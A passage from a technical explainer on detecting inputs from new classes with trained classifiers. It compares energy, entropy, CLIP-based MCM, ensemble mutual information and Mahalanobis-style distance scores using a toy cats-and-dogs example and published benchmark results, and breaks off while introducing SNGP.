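With the original logits, a threshold of about 1.0 accepts 95% of cats and dogs. The detector flags a rabbit at the centre of Q, but only about a third of the rabbits in Q fall below the threshold. A rabbit at the centre of R gets the same score as a typical dog, and one at the centre of P scores higher than almost all the training data. The log-sum-exp and the other scores in the table all depend only on how far *x*₁ is from zero. All six therefore rank the animals identically, so the other five do no better than softmax confidence on any of the three clusters.

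With logits based on distance, a threshold of about −3 accepts 95% of cats and dogs, and the detector flags the centres of all three clusters. Energy can therefore provide information that softmax confidence lacks, but only if the network's logits contain it.

### Results on photographs

Real networks often have lower logits for unknown images. Liu, Owens and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six sets of unknown images, including house numbers, textures and scenes. Replacing softmax confidence with energy reduced the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919, and on textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Energy was better at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images but worse at some others. All six are far test sets, so the gain may not carry over to near ones.

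Energy does less well in later comparisons on ImageNet. Liu, Lochman and Zach tested the scores on several networks with four sets of unknown images. The table gives the average AUROC for two of the networks, the convolutional ResNet-50-D and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The last column averages the results for these two and two others.

| Score | ResNet-50-D | ViT | Four networks |
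|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.780 | 0.893 | 0.812 |
| Entropy | 0.788 | 0.919 | 0.826 |
| Maximum logit | 0.755 | 0.946 | 0.811 |
| Energy | 0.713 | 0.949 | 0.788 |
| GEN | 0.828 | 0.943 | 0.858 |

Energy is the best of the five scores on the transformer and the worst on ResNet-50-D, so a score chosen from results on one of these networks could easily be a bad choice for the other. GEN has the best average, but its average FPR@95 is still 53%. Liu, Lochman and Zach acknowledge that researchers in this field usually evaluate detectors directly on the test sets, which isn't realistic for deployment. They also tried GEN on two collections of scenes they had not used before, and it still did better than the other scores.

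Entropy has only a small advantage over softmax confidence in this table. Similarly, *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found no significant gain from entropy on networks with the usual overconfidence. Entropy did much better on networks trained with a different loss that leaves the probabilities more spread out. How a network was trained can therefore matter more than the formula used to score its outputs.

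More recent work found a similar result. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) replaces the usual logarithmic loss in training and scores inputs by ordinary entropy. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the new loss raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.884 to 0.949, but on CIFAR-100, the near set, only from 0.862 to 0.872. Such results can also be unstable. With the usual loss, the AUROC on house numbers had a standard deviation of 0.034 across training runs from different random starting points, because some of the resulting networks labelled the digits with great confidence. With the new loss, the standard deviation was 0.013.

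If engineers have examples of unknown inputs, they can train the classifier to give them higher energy than known inputs. Liu, Owens and colleagues continued training their network with a penalty on known images whose energy was above one limit and on outliers whose energy was below another. Using outliers from a large collection of small web images, they reduced the average FPR@95 from 33% to 3%. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, sets the two limits from the energies a trained classifier gives known and unknown validation images.

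This gives up the main advantage of output scores, which is that they need no outliers, and it may also make the classifier less accurate on altered images of the known classes. Li and colleagues used a closely related method, training a CIFAR-10 network to give every class equal probability on outliers, and its accuracy on such altered images fell by more than 10%. Many users would not want a detector that treats images from a deteriorating camera as a new class.

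### Ambiguous known inputs and confident new ones

Li and colleagues object that all these scores indicate whether a classifier is unsure which known label to choose, whereas an engineer wants to know whether any known label is right. A classifier can be unsure how to label an input from a known class and can confidently mislabel one from a new class.

Li and colleagues tested the first kind of error with ImageNet photographs that show objects from more than one of the thousand classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and that human annotators had given every label that applied. These photographs count as known data because they come from the same collection as the training images. Several networks were still much less certain about them than about other known images, and uncertainty separated them from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6. A detector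 would flag many of them just because they have more than one correct label.

In principle, energy could avoid this error. Logits of (8, 8, 1) give a confidence of only 0.50, but their log-sum-exp is 8.7, higher than for the confident input with logits (8, 2, 1). The low AUROC suggests that networks trained with one label per image don't reliably give high logits to two classes at once.

The second kind of error is more serious for someone looking for a new class. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknown images, maximum logit, energy and entropy each had an average FPR@95 above 60%, similar to the 66.5% for softmax confidence. The choice of score mattered for some sets. On a collection of textures, the average FPR@95 was 49% for maximum logit and 60% for softmax confidence. On unknown classes from ImageNet's wider collection, which are closer to the known ones, maximum logit did worse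 than softmax confidence with a standard ResNet-50 (80% against 77%).

An average over a whole collection can also hide a class on which the detector fails. In the texture collection, all the output scores that Li and colleagues tried performed about as well as chance on the "striped" category, and a ResNet-50 labelled many of the striped images with high confidence. In deployment, new classes may arrive one at a time, so good detection of other classes doesn't help a hospital or wildlife reserve if the new class it encounters is one that the detector misses.

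Li and colleagues found high acceptance rates for text as well. They used a version of the language model BART trained on the Multi-NLI data set to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on known data. They then gave it sentence pairs from two other data sets: SNLI, which uses image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The four output scores had an FPR@95 of 95% to 96% on SNLI and 83% to 88% on QNLI.

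At that threshold, the scores accepted SNLI pairs and known pairs at the same rate, so they carried practically no information about which pairs were unfamiliar. This is weak evidence about new classes, though, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. The style of the text is new, but one of BART's labels is still correct for every pair, so accepting them may be the right decision. QNLI is closer to a new class because its task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

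Output scores are still reasonable to use despite these failures. Li and colleagues themselves describe the simple ones as highly competitive, and report that softmax confidence tends to match the best methods even on more sophisticated benchmarks. Uncertainty about the label is different from membership of a new class, but the two often occur together. GEN's AUROC of 0.858 is far above chance, and a team can compute GEN from a deployed classifier's outputs without its training data or internal features. Such a score is a sensible first detector and a baseline that any more demanding method should beat. However, a low rate of flags isn't good evidence that no new class is present.

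### Models that classify by class names

Some image classifiers have no output layer trained on a fixed list of classes. The best known, CLIP, was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. It converts each image or phrase into a list of numbers of the same length, and its training made the lists for matching images and text similar. To classify an image, a user writes a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each known class, and CLIP chooses the phrase whose list has the highest cosine similarity to the image's list. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, so it cannot exceed 1.

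Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a detection score called maximum concept matching, or MCM. If $s_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase for class *i*, then

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. This is softmax confidence with similarities in place of logits, and the detector flags an image when the score is low.

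Softmax can discard useful information about the level of an ordinary classifier's logits, but Ming and colleagues argue that it helps with CLIP. The highest similarity is often about the same for known and unknown images, but for a known image it stands out more from the rest. If one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three class names, and another has 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28, the highest similarity is the same for both, but MCM gives 0.356 to the first and 0.338 to the second. These values are useful for ranking images but not as probabilities of being right.

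With a high enough temperature, MCM provably accepts no more unknown images than the highest similarity alone does. The proof assumes that an unknown image's second-highest similarity is close, on average, to all the lower ones. This is plausible for a picture of a tree when the known classes are animals, but less plausible for a wolf when the list contains a few dog breeds among hundreds of unrelated objects, since the wolf may resemble several breeds and nothing else.

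With all thousand ImageNet classes as the known classes, MCM had an average AUROC of 0.915 on four sets of unknown images, without any training on ImageNet. On the same four sets, its average FPR@95 rose from 0.3% with ten known ImageNet classes to 33% with a hundred. Having more known classes gives an unknown image more chances to resemble one of them.

Other methods add names of things that are not known classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give the general formula. With *C* known names and *M* negative labels, whose similarities to the image are $\hat{s}_m(x)$, the score is

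$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{s_c(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\hat{s}_m(x)/\tau}}$$

This is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names. Rozumnyi and colleagues use τ = 0.01, which greatly magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose the known names are "dog" and "cat", and a photograph of a rabbit has a similarity of 0.26 to "dog" and 0.24 to "cat". At this temperature, its MCM score is 0.88. If "rabbit" is a negative label with a similarity of 0.29, the new score is only 0.05. If the only negative label is "sofa", with a similarity of 0.15, the new score is above 0.9999 and the detector accepts the photograph as a known class.

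The result therefore depends on which negative labels the developers choose. NegLabel takes them from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the known names. This makes known images less likely to be rejected, but it also leaves out the names closest to the known classes, which a new dog breed would match best. EOE asks a language model for categories that could be confused with the known ones, and adds a penalty term to the formula. Classes similar to the known ones remain difficult for all of these methods. On the mislabelled ImageNet photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, no combination of model and detector had an FPR@95 below 51%.

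In these experiments, a class is "new" if it is missing from the user's list, even though CLIP may well have been trained on many captioned pictures of it. CLIP's training data contains no pictures of a disease that first appears after training, and developers cannot add that disease to a list of negative labels until it has a name.

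## Scoring disagreement among several models

The output scores described so far come from a single classifier. But many classifiers usually fit a finite training set equally well, and they can differ on inputs unlike the training data. In the plane of cats and dogs, two classifiers with identical training losses gave opposite labels to a rabbit at the centre of R. Engineers can use this by giving several plausible models the same input and measuring how much their answers differ.

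Researchers use disagreement among models to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. More training data should reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and remains no matter how much data is collected. For example, it is high for an animal at (0, 0), halfway between the cats and the dogs.

### Three ways to obtain several models

A deep ensemble is the most direct method. Engineers train the same kind of network several times on the whole training set, each time from different random starting weights, and average the probabilities. Training ten members takes ten times as much computation as training one. For this reason, most deep ensembles have only five to ten members, according to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

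Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same input through the network perhaps ten times. Different units are off each time, so each pass uses a slightly different model.

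The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It replaces the trained weights $\hat\theta$ with a Gaussian distribution centred on them, from which engineers draw as many models as they want:

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\, H^{-1})$$

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, summed over the training examples, so it measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. The more a small change in a weight raises the loss, the narrower the distribution for that weight. Engineers often apply the method only to the last layer, where *H* is much smaller.

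For example, the best weight for the second measurement in the plane is zero, but a finite training set cannot determine it exactly. The entry of *H* for this weight is the sum of $p(1-p)x_2^2$ over the training animals, where *p* is the predicted probability of "dog". This quantity averages about 0.017, so for 1,500 animals the sum is about 26 and the weight's standard deviation is 1/√26, or about 0.2. Models with weights of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 are therefore all plausible.

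### Splitting the predictive entropy

Suppose there are *M* members, and member *m* gives class *k* the probability $p_k^{(m)}$. Let $\bar p_k$ be the average over the members. The entropy of these average probabilities is the predictive entropy:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k = -\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_k p_k^{(m)} \log \bar p_k$$

The logarithm of $\bar p_k$ equals the logarithm of $p_k^{(m)}$ minus the logarithm of their ratio, $p_k^{(m)}/\bar p_k$. Substituting this splits the entropy into two parts:

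$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sum_k p_k^{(m)}\log\frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected entropy is the average of the members' entropies, and researchers usually take it as the aleatoric part. The mutual information measures how far the members' probabilities are from their average. It is zero if all members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise, and researchers take it as the epistemic part. The name comes from information theory, where it means how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Here the variables are a member picked at random and a label drawn from that member's probabilities.

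Two members and two classes are enough to see the difference. The values below are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

| Probability of "dog" from each member | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Predictive entropy is the same in the last two rows, although both members are unsure in one and confidently disagree in the other. Mutual information is high only when they disagree. It could therefore avoid a fault of the single-model scores, which flag inputs from known classes just because their labels are ambiguous.

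Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. With two classes, it is highest when half the members are certain of one label and half are certain of the other. If the members' probabilities are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance, mutual information is only 28% of its maximum. They also point out that the expected entropy is only an estimate of the true ambiguity, and that a poorly informed model will estimate it badly.

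### When the members agree on a new class

For the three members with weights of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 on the second measurement, the log-odds of "dog" are 4*x*₁ − 0.2*x*₂, 4*x*₁ and 4*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂.

| Point | Members' probabilities of "dog" | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous known animal, (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Centre of Q, (0, 6) | 0.23, 0.50, 0.77 | 0.693 | 0.101 |
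| Centre of R, (2, 6) | 0.9989, 0.9997, 0.9999 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

The rabbit at Q and the ambiguous animal have the same average probabilities, so softmax confidence and entropy cannot separate them even after averaging, but mutual information can. At R, however, all three members are more than 99.8% confident that the rabbit is a dog, because they rely mainly on the first measurement, which strongly suggests "dog". Mutual information is therefore close to zero at R, even though the members' log-odds differ by as much as at Q. A change of 1.2 in the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.77 but raises a probability of 0.9997 only to 0.9999.

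A threshold of about 0.001 on the mutual information accepts 95% of cats and dogs, so a detector accepts the rabbit at the centre of R. Over the whole clusters the results are better than that suggests:

| Cluster | Share flagged using one model's softmax confidence | Share flagged using mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 0% |
| Q | 33% | 88% |
| R | 5% | 34% |

The gain depends on the members having access to the second measurement, so feature collapse would remove the gain. The risk is greatest with a last-layer Laplace approximation, because all its members use the same features. The members of a deep ensemble each learn their own features, but for the same task. The members do not disagree at P, because the second measurement is near zero there.

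### Experiments with images and in two dimensions

Ensembles did well in an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on distorted photographs and on house numbers. An ensemble of ten had the highest accuracy on the distorted photographs and was the best calibrated when the distortions were strong. Its predictions also had high entropy on house numbers. Most of the benefit came from the first five members. Single networks with twice as many filters did not get the same benefit, so extra capacity alone does not explain the gain.

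The results were worse when the known classes were handwritten digits. Most of the methods, which included Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, gave confident, low-entropy predictions on Not-MNIST, a set of letters. On house numbers, temperature scaling produced even higher entropy than the ensemble. But temperature scaling also raises the entropy of known images, so high entropy on a new class is not enough to detect it.

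Wimmer and colleagues compared how a deep ensemble of ten networks and ten models drawn from a Laplace approximation divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. They trained the networks to tell upright rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons, a class missing from training. Both methods gave higher uncertainty for the polygons than for the rectangles, as a detector would need. But almost all of the increase was epistemic for the Laplace models, whereas the ensemble's increase was split between the two parts. The Laplace models' total uncertainty was also about five times as high as the ensemble's.

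The researchers also gave the models rectangles increasingly close to squares. These shapes are ambiguous between the two known classes, so the aleatoric part of the uncertainty should rise. It did for the ensemble, but the Laplace models again put most of the increase into the epistemic part. A detector using their mutual information might therefore flag squares along with polygons. A threshold tuned for one method is unlikely to suit the other, and splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not reliably separate ambiguous shapes from new ones.

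In other tests, mutual information was low even when the models classified poorly. When Wimmer and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to three pixels by three, the ensemble's accuracy fell sharply, but its epistemic uncertainty, as measured by mutual information, stayed close to zero. The Laplace models' epistemic uncertainty was more sensitive to the loss of detail.

Data with only two measurements per input make it easy to see what members do far from their training data, which shapes and photographs do not show. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, generated two overlapping classes of points around a common centre. In one version of the data, points were typically 10 units from the centre in one class and 18 units in the other. They trained several kinds of model on 250 to 10,000 points and tested them at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000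 units.

The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the members' probabilities. Far from the training data, both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with ReLU networks gave nearly all the probability to one class, with a standard deviation of about zero, because the members extrapolated the same way. One ensemble, trained on 5,000 points, did disagree, but its estimates were extremely noisy, and the researchers consider this unusual for a well-trained ensemble. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions return to a neutral starting point away from the data, gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty.

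Grefsrud and colleagues tried many network sizes and training settings. Some of the networks produced more uncertainty far from the data, but these usually classified the known points badly. Replacing the ReLU with tanh, which levels off for large inputs, sometimes helped without reducing accuracy. The study covers only three artificial data sets and does not test the Laplace approximation. Still, it shows that separately trained networks can all have the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for a single ReLU network, and that averaging does not remove it.

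### Experiments with medical data

In medical records, a new group of patients is likely to differ from the familiar ones in a combination of measurements. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used two collections of intensive-care records from American hospitals, with 21,139 and 38,072 stays. Their networks predicted from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital. They removed one group at a time, such as people with epilepsy or thyroid disorders, from the training set and tested whether the models were more uncertain about that group.

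The methods tested included single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and three kinds of ensemble. None could reliably tell the omitted patients from the familiar ones, except when the omitted patients were newborns, who differed from the other patients in the largest share of measurements. The ensembles predicted deaths about as well as a single network, so poor performance on the main task does not explain the failure.

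In a second test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. A faulty device or a data-entry error could produce such values, and uncertainty ought to increase with the size of the error. Instead, the AUROC of most models fell to well below 0.5, because they assigned lower uncertainty to the corrupted records than to the real ones. This is consistent with how ReLU networks behave far from their training data. One type of ensemble, which holds each member's weights near a different random starting point, avoided the problem but was slightly less accurate.

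The omitted patients are not a new class in the sense used here, since each either survived or died and the network had learned both labels. Ulmer and colleagues chose this design because they thought new labels unlikely in a task with two outcomes. A network that correctly predicts an epileptic patient's risk may not need to be uncertain. The test shows that model uncertainty is a poor guide to whether patients resemble those in the training set, but it does not show how well ensembles would detect a new disease when the task is diagnosis.

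*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift* (Xia, Han and Mascolo, 2022) found similar weaknesses with recordings of coughs, breathing and heartbeats. The researchers added noise, removed segments or distorted the signals at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell sharply, but uncertainty did not always rise. In detecting COVID-19 from coughs, most methods became less uncertain under one type of corruption at every level. The researchers also tried to pick out corrupted breathing recordings using the predictive entropy of an ensemble, but the accuracy was below 0.6, when guessing would give 0.5.

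The classifiers made more mistakes on these corrupted inputs, and the ensemble often failed to detect the increase, although it did slightly better than the other methods. The corruptions are covariate shift, so a detector that ignored them might still be useful if it flagged new diseases.

### Whether more data removes the disagreement

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach on theoretical grounds. As the number of training examples from the known classes grows without limit, the range of plausible models narrows to one, and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for every input, even though new classes still exist. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty does not measure whether an input is new, and that collecting more examples of the known classes could make a detector worse.

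To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues trained a linear layer on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, then applied the Laplace approximation to that layer. As they added training data, the distribution of the layer's weights narrowed and detection worsened until it was close to that of a single model.

One reply is that real networks are far from having unlimited data. Li and colleagues accept that deep ensembles often represent the range of plausible models relatively well. In the plane, the amount of data also matters less than the objection implies. With 150,000 training animals instead of 1,500, the standard deviation of the weight on the second measurement drops from 0.2 to 0.02. If the three members' weights shrink in proportion, the mutual information at the centre of Q drops from 0.10 to 0.0012. But the cats' and dogs' scores shrink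 by roughly the same factor, as does the threshold that accepts 95% of them, so the detector flags almost the same rabbits.

Li and colleagues plot the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction, which necessarily approaches the single model's confidence as the members become more alike. Their experiment is good evidence against relying on averaged confidence when there is plenty of data. It is weaker evidence against mutual information, which can keep the inputs in the same order while its values shrink. However, random differences between training runs could swamp very small values.

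A second reply is that the members of a deep ensemble may disagree even with unlimited training data. A linear layer has so few weights that enough data can determine all of them. A deep network is far more flexible, and parts of it may affect only inputs unlike any in the training set. Data from the known classes then cannot force the ensemble's members to agree on those inputs. The two classifiers that gave opposite labels at the centre of R differ in this way, and an ensemble of those two would have a mutual information of 0.69 there, almost the maximum.

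However, ordinary training does not ensure that the members differ in this useful way. The ensembles of Grefsrud and colleagues could have disagreed far from the data but hardly ever did. Li and colleagues' objection does not rule out disagreement as a detector, but a low disagreement score is therefore weak evidence that an input belongs to a known class. The more immediate problem is that models trained for the same task tend to learn the same distinctions.

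### Combining disagreement with other measures

Engineers can make the members more diverse by using different kinds of classifier. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a system that does this to decide whether to accept or reject a classifier's prediction. SPROUT combines up to nine types of uncertainty measure, including softmax confidence, entropy and agreement with other classifiers. A second model, trained on correct and incorrect predictions from many data sets, makes the decision.

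The combination caught many mistakes. AlexNet, an older network, mislabelled 16.7% of the images in Food-101, a collection of food photographs. With SPROUT, only 3.3% of the images were both mislabelled and accepted. A simple classifier of network traffic had an error rate of 22.6%, and SPROUT rejected all of its mistakes and almost none of its correct predictions. But SPROUT caught only a small share of the errors on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. It also made classification four to five times slower.

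Disagreement measures contributed more to the decision model than any other kind. For images, the measures that compare the classifier with other networks had 59% of the total importance, while softmax confidence and entropy together had 33%. For tables with labelled training data, comparisons with other classifiers had 87%. These values are only a rough guide, because related measures can share or take over one another's contribution, but the difference is large.

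Khokhar and colleagues tested SPROUT on mistakes among known classes, so their results do not show how well it would detect a new one. Algorithms that disagree about a hard-to-classify cat can still all label a rabbit from cluster R as a dog. A nearest-neighbour classifier would do so because the closest training animals are mostly dogs, and a model that fits a Gaussian cloud to each class would do so because the dog cloud is closer. SPROUT also includes an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and tries to reconstruct it, with larger errors expected on unfamiliar inputs. Reconstruction error accounted for only 2% of the importance for labelled tables and 9% for images. It might be much more important in a system trained to find new classes, because an autoencoder does not have to choose between "cat" and "dog".

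## Scoring distance from the training data

Softmax confidence, entropy and mutual information all failed to detect cluster P, the rabbits on the far side of the dogs. A distance score measures how far an input lies from the training examples, so it can flag an input even if every model labels it with complete confidence.

The simplest distance score in the plane of cats and dogs is the distance to the nearest class centre. The table gives this distance for the centre of each rabbit cluster, and the share of the whole cluster that a detector flags if its threshold accepts 95% of cats and dogs. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the first measurement alone, which is the only feature the classifier uses.

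| Cluster | Distance, both measurements | Share flagged | Distance, first measurement only | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 96% | 4 | 98% |
| Q | 6.3 | 100% | 2 | 13% |
| R | 6 | 100% | 0 | 5% |

A score can detect R only if it still uses the second measurement. Without that measurement, the detector also misses most of Q, because those rabbits lie between the two clouds and are rarely more than two units from the nearer centre. Softmax confidence with the same feature flags more of Q, 33%.

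For images, engineers usually compute distances using a network's features. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same kind of object.

### Mahalanobis distance and two variants

To set up a Mahalanobis detector, engineers pass the training examples through the network and record the features *h*. They average the features within each class to find its centre, $\mu_c$. Then they subtract from each example the centre of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from what remains. This matrix describes how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The squared distance from an input to class *c* is

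$$d_c^2(x) = \bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\!\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

and the detection score is the smallest of these distances over all the classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ converts differences into standard deviations. A difference of 1 counts as ten standard deviations in a feature that normally varies by 0.1, but as only a tenth of one in a feature that varies by 10. In the plane, both measurements have a standard deviation of one within each class, so the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance in the table. The method works best if every class forms an elliptical cloud of the same shape, which real features may not do.

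Relative Mahalanobis distance adds a second step. Engineers fit a single Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance to its centre, $d_0^2$:

$$\min_c d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x)$$

The subtraction removes directions in which the known classes do not differ from each other. In the plane, the overall centre is (0, 0), and the overall variance is 5 for the first measurement and 1 for the second. For the dog class, the relative score is therefore

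$$(x_1-2)^2 + x_2^2 - \frac{x_1^2}{5} - x_2^2 = (x_1-2)^2 - \frac{x_1^2}{5}$$

The second measurement has cancelled out, so the centre of R and the centre of the dogs both score −0.8, even though the detector was given both measurements. This is useful if the second measurement is just noise, but harmful if a new class differs from the known ones only in that measurement.

Mahalanobis++ divides each input's feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) cites evidence that this makes detection more reliable across network designs. But dividing by the length also discards any information the length carried, so the centre of P at (6, 0) and the centre of the dogs at (2, 0) both become (1, 0).

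### Nearest neighbours and ViM

Nearest-neighbour scores can be used without assuming that classes are elliptical. Engineers store the features of the training examples, usually scaled to length one, and score a new input by its distance to the *k*-th closest of them. This suits a class shaped like a crescent, whose centre lies in the empty space inside the curve. The choice of *k* matters if the training set contains mistakes. With *k* = 1, a single stray rabbit among the training animals could prevent new rabbits close to it from being detected, whereas with *k* = 10 it would take ten. The main drawback is having to store and search the training features.

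ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a distance with the classifier's logits. Engineers find the main directions in which the training features vary, and measure how much of a new input's features lies outside those directions. They call this part the residual, *r*. They multiply it by a constant *a*, chosen so that *ar* is on average as large as the highest logit in the training data, and treat the result as the logit of an extra class:

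$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{a r(x)}}{e^{a r(x)} + \sum_i e^{z_i(x)}}$$

A high value suggests a new class. In the plane, the main direction is the first measurement, so the residual is the size of the second, and *a* is about 5. At the centre of R, the extra logit is 30, far above the dog logit of 4, so the score is almost 1. At the centre of P, the residual is zero and the dog logit is 12, so the score is 0.000006, lower than the 0.018 at the centre of the dogs.

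The next table gives the share of each cluster that these scores flag in the plane, using both measurements.

| Score | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 92% | 30% | 5% |
| Mahalanobis after scaling to length one | 0% | 99% | 78% |
| ViM | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The plane suits plain Mahalanobis distance unusually well because both known classes are Gaussian and there are only two measurements. On photographs, it is often the worst of these methods. Yahiaoui and colleagues compared the methods on several networks and reported the following AUROCs on near and far test sets. The CIFAR-100 network is a ResNet-18.

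| Score | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, ResNet-50, near | ImageNet, ResNet-50, far | ImageNet, ViT, near | ImageNet, ViT, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.587 | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.864 | 0.801 | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.802 | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.741 | 0.908 |
| ViM | 0.750 | 0.721 | 0.927 | 0.770 | 0.928 |

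With ResNet-50, plain Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance on the near sets, and the relative form recovers most of the lost performance. The two perform almost equally with the vision transformer. Nearest-neighbour distance and ViM easily beat softmax confidence on far sets but not reliably on near ones. Distance scores are most useful for detecting classes that differ greatly from the known ones, and less useful for similar classes, such as a new dog breed.

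### Missing features and irrelevant features

A distance score can fail because the features don't distinguish the new class from the known ones, or because irrelevant variation in the features hides the difference. The second problem does not arise in the plane. Suppose a network has 2,048 features, as ResNet-50 does, all independent with a standard deviation of one. A new class differs from a known class by six standard deviations in one feature, as R differs from the dogs, and not at all in the others. For known inputs, the squared distance to the class centre averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64. The new class adds only 36 to the average, so the AUROC is about 0.65. If the engineers could keep only 32 features, including the useful one, the AUROC would be about 0.99.

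Li and colleagues measured both problems on two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The new classes were textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a near set of photographs from ImageNet's wider collection.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each combination of network and test set to find out what the features contained. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns to separate known from unknown inputs using labelled features of both. They then tested it on further examples. Even with these labels, which a real detector lacks before the new class arrives, the oracle couldn't completely separate the two groups on the harder sets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one cannot. But the oracle's error is a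 reasonable estimate of what a simple score could achieve.

They then measured how much irrelevant features hurt detection. They found the main directions of variation in the features of known and unknown images together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever worked best. Computing Mahalanobis distance from these directions instead of all the features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The networks had learned features that distinguished many of the unknown images, but the score gave those features too little weight.

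Engineers can't use the same 32 directions for every future class, because new classes differ from the known ones in different ways, as P and R do in the plane. With one of the transformers, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only known data. On ImageNet-OOD, neither matched the selection that used unknown images, and on the transformers they improved little or not at all on plain Mahalanobis distance.

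Larger networks reduce both kinds of error, but slowly. The largest network Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on images from across the internet. With its features, the oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary scores did worse, and using unknown images to select features again recovered much of the difference. For a network of this kind, knowing which features to use may help more than a better distance formula, but that knowledge has to come from examples of the new class, which can be unlabelled.

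### Training a network to preserve distances

If the features have lost the difference between a new class and a known one, engineers can change how they train the network. SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process developed by Liu, Padhy and their colleagues, starts with a residual network, in which each block adds a correction *g*(*x*) to its input *x*. SNGP limits the weights so that the correction changes by less than the input does. If it changes by at most a fraction *c* of the distance between two inputs *a* and *b*, then

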